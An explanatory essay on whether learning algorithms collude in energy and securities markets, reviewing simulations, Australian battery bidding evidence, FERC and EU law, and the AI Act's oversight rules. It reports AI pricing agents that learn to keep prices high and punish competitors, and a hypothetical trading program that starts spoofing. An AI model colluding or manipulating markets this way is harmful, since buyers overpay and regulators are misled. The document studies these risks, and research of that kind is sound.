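The best-known experiment on this question used a simulated market with few sellers, not an energy market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in this market. The programs could not communicate and had no prior information about the market, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. According to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), they typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. At that share, each generator in the two-generator example would make a profit of €1,350 an hour.

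Calvano and colleagues' programs also punished competitors that cut their prices. This matters because programs can end up with high prices by accident. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, which rewards and punishments sustain, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Buyers pay too much in both cases. More experimentation might end spurious collusion, but programs that collude genuinely have already learned that undercutting is punished.

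In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both kinds of behaviour in a simulated securities market. In each round, a few traders learn what an asset is really worth. If they all trade heavily on this information, the price quickly reflects it and leaves them little profit. They earn more if they all trade cautiously, but each could then gain by trading more than the others.

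Q-learning programs acted as these informed traders. Each program received the asset's current value and its value and price from the previous round, but not the other programs' orders. Other simulated traders bought and sold at random, and a market maker set the price according to the total orders it received.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored short-term news, the programs learned to use the price as a signal. They traded cautiously if the last price move was only moderate and heavily if it was large, because a large move suggested that one of them had stopped trading cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

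With more random trading, the programs could no longer tell from the price what the others had done, but profits often remained above the competitive level. The cause was a learning error that the paper calls "artificial stupidity". If a program trades heavily and loses money because of random orders, it gives heavy trading a low value and rarely tries it again, so it doesn't find out that the loss was bad luck. But if a lucky result makes an action look too good, the program repeats it and soon corrects the mistake.

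The closest equivalent in energy is futures trading by a few well-informed firms. The experiment suggests that hiding prices or orders from competitors might prevent the first kind of collusion but not the second.

### Learning agents in electricity auctions

Electricity auctions are a plausible place for tacit collusion because the same few generators often compete many times a day. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated four generators on a network with seven locations. The generators could produce 157 MW in total, and demand was between 66 and 96 MW. They created 18 markets by varying demand, the differences in generators' costs and whether the power lines had limits, and ran each market for 100,000 rounds.

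Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level without line limits but much higher with them, particularly when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. When a line is full, a local generator faces less competition from distant ones and can charge more without cooperating with any of them.

To distinguish this market power from collusion, the researchers tested three of the markets with line limits. They forced one generator to undercut the others and checked whether the others punished it and later returned to their previous bids. They retrained the programs with little memory and little weight on future profits to see whether the punishment disappeared. Finally, they let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid to see whether undercutting raised profits at first but later left the generators worse off.

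The two markets with low demand met all three criteria for collusion. The third, with medium demand, met none, although its prices were also above the competitive level. Even in the low-demand markets, bids did not consistently fall when the programs lost their memory, which suggests that line limits explained part of the high prices.

Two out of three does not mean that collusion is common, because the researchers chose the markets where it seemed most likely. The training method may also have made coordination easier, since part of the training software could use information about the whole market, including data that competing companies would normally keep private. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou describe their results as an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

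*PowerMarketJax* (2026) found high prices without collusion in a simulated day-ahead market with 66 generators. Four kinds of learning program ended up bidding about 1.5 times their cost, so a plant with costs of €40 per MWh would bid €60. At that level, no generator could gain by raising only its own bid, although all would have earned much more by raising their bids together. In two other test networks, the programs bid between 1.07 and 1.29 times their cost.

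Whether collusion or market power raises the price makes little difference to buyers. The offer tests in US electricity markets limit both, because they compare offers with costs regardless of how a firm arrived at its offer. But small increases can still pass. With the $100 margin in the earlier example, a plant with costs of $50 could offer its power at $75 and pass the test.

### From simulations to real markets

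One objection to these experiments is that learning takes too long. 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years in an hourly market and almost a year even in a five-minute market. Fuel prices, power plants and competitors would change in the meantime.

Firms can avoid much of this delay by training their programs in a simulator first. Newer methods also learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites research from 2026 in which programs reached high prices after much less training than Q-learning needs. Simulator training and faster learning weaken the objection but do not remove it, because a program trained against simulated competitors may not be able to coordinate with real ones that use different software.

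The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's experiment, demand and costs never changed within a market, so a fall in price had to come from someone's bid. In a real auction, stronger wind could also lower the price, which makes it harder to punish the right behaviour. Dou and colleagues' results suggest that this uncertainty could prevent collusion based on punishment but leave the learning error in place.

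The results also depend on the algorithm. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* tested two "no-regret" algorithms, which learn to do at least about as well as the best fixed price would have. Both arrived at competitive prices in a market where Q-learning programs colluded. But it also proves that other no-regret algorithms can reach arbitrarily high prices, so a regulator could not treat them all as safe. The title refers to a stricter condition, under which programs avoid choices that are worse than some alternative whatever their competitors do.

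Together, the experiments are good evidence that learning programs can collude without being instructed to, but they cannot show how often this happens in energy markets.

### Three kinds of collusion

The Gas Market Task Force's June 2026 report for the European Commission distinguishes three ways algorithms could be involved in collusion. Firms could agree to fix prices and use algorithms to carry out the agreement. Several firms could use the same system, which then coordinates their behaviour, an arrangement competition lawyers call "hub and spoke". Or AI systems could learn to coordinate without any communication or shared data, as in the simulations.

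The best evidence from a real electricity market concerns shared software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examines the bids of large Australian batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. Owners set general goals and limits, and the software calculates and submits the bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider was known.

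Batteries with the same software changed their bids at similar times, but this is weak evidence of coordination. Two programs that use the same forecast will both raise their asking prices when it predicts a shortage, even if each is trading only for its owner's benefit. Eschenbaum therefore looked for cases where a battery earned less than it could have, in a way that helped its competitors.

Suppose a battery could sell another 10 MW for five minutes and earn its owner $50 after all costs. The extra power would lower the market price by $1.28 per MWh. If competitors with the same software were selling a total of 500 MW at the time, they would lose about $53 between them. An owner interested only in its own profit would sell the power, but software that maximised the combined profit of all its users would hold it back.

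Eschenbaum recalculated market results with changed bids and found that batteries did hold back in this way during the evening peak. The effect appeared only when one provider's software controlled more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity whose bids were close to the market price. It cost consumers an estimated $5.5 million a year. To check for coincidence, Eschenbaum put together 500 comparable groups of batteries with different software, and none explained the behaviour as well as the real groups did.

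This is strong evidence of a pattern, but it does not show what caused it. The providers might have designed their software to behave this way, or the behaviour might have emerged from how the software calculates bids. The study infers each battery's costs from a model, and the $5.5 million estimate assumes that all other bids would have stayed the same. The study also does not show that the software used reinforcement learning.

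A market can have many battery owners but few software providers. The task force found that thousands of firms trade gas in the EU's wholesale market, which should make tacit collusion harder than among four generators. But if many of those firms used the same software, ownership figures would overstate the competition between them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* adds that agents trained on similar data or running the same model may make the same mistakes. Eschenbaum had to compile the list of batteries and their providers by hand, and a regulator would need similar information to check for shared software.

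The task force recommended that the Commission, ACER, ESMA and national authorities look more closely at how algorithms, including AI-based ones, affect gas prices.

### Who intended the trade?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement, communication or intent. The legal point is fair, but it does not make the higher prices less harmful to buyers. Dou and colleagues treat the same difficulty as a gap in the law, because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent, and these programs need neither.

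Market manipulation raises a similar problem. FERC's anti-manipulation rule, adopted in January 2006 in Order 670, prohibits fraud and deceit in wholesale electricity and gas trading but requires scienter, a culpable state of mind such as intent or recklessness. An offer strategy can be enough to break the rule. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in April 2026 FERC approved a settlement with the energy company Terra-Gen, whose offer strategy for two wind farms with batteries in California had breached the rule, according to FERC staff.

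Suppose a firm tells a learning program only to maximise profit, and in March the program starts spoofing. If nobody at the firm expected this, proving intent for the first day would be difficult. But if the firm's surveillance flagged the pattern in March and managers let the program continue until June because it was profitable, investigators would have a much stronger case.

FERC's first guidance on AI in energy trading, published on 19 November 2026 with its annual enforcement report, takes this approach. According to Baker Botts, FERC wrote that using AI is neither a defence nor "a pathway around the scienter element", and that how people train and monitor an AI system "will be critical in determining the intent" behind its trades.

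The guidance recommends that firms regularly test AI-generated strategies on historical market data, known as back-testing, and audit them for signs of manipulation. Firms should train their models to recognise and avoid manipulation, for instance with data from past enforcement cases. Baker Botts notes that the training prompts and instructions FERC wants firms to keep may count as trading records, which some electricity sellers must store for five years. Employees should learn that the firm remains responsible when AI recommends or directs a trade.

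These recommendations are not binding, but Baker Botts warns that ignoring them could count against a firm in an investigation. Following them also gives a firm a way to show that it tried to prevent manipulation. Monitoring a system as little as possible in order to claim ignorance would be risky, because investigators could treat the lack of monitoring as recklessness.

Back-testing is more useful for finding spoofing than collusion. A back-test on historical data can reveal suspicious cancellations, but it would not show how two programs punish each other's price cuts, because the competitors in the data can't react to the program. To test for that, a firm would need a simulated market with competitors that respond, as in the electricity experiments.

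EU law relies less on intent. Under REMIT, an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The Finnish decision against Kinect Energy, for example, concerned a negligent error. A regulator could therefore act against the program in the example from its first day, without proving that anyone at the firm meant it to mislead the market. Intent still matters for attempted manipulation, and it can affect the penalty.

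This makes spoofing by a learning program easier to punish in the EU than in the US, but it may not help much against tacit collusion. A generator that offers power at €70 and is willing to sell at that price does not obviously send a false signal. REMIT also prohibits securing prices at an artificial level, but a regulator would have to show that €70 was artificial rather than the result of scarcity or ordinary market power. EU competition law normally requires some form of agreement or coordination between firms, which is hard to prove if their programs have never communicated.

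### Does the EU AI Act cover energy trading?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it and stop it safely.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and energy trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. A battery's trading program is meant to earn money, so it would not normally qualify as a safety component, even if it learns its own strategy. The financial uses on the list are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance.

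A trading program is very different from the safety components of critical infrastructure described in the Act's recitals. Those components directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Examples include systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms. The Act also defines safety components partly by whether their failure would endanger people or property, so someone could argue that a trading program qualifies because a large error might leave the grid short of power. But the grid operator has reserves and controls to keep a bad trade from causing a blackout.

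An AI system that detects dangerous overloads and disconnects equipment would be a much clearer case. The grid operator's dispatch software is harder to classify because it helps keep the system secure but is also necessary for normal operation, which seems to put it outside the recitals' description. Optimisation software that only follows formulas written by people may not count as AI under the Act.

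Article 14 was due to apply to the high-risk uses on the list from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year as part of the EU's "Digital Omnibus" postponed this to 2 December 2027. Even then, the main oversight duties for learning systems that trade energy will come from MiFID II and REMIT. MiFID II may require a firm to retest such a system after retraining it, but neither law requires the firm to explain the strategy the system has learned.
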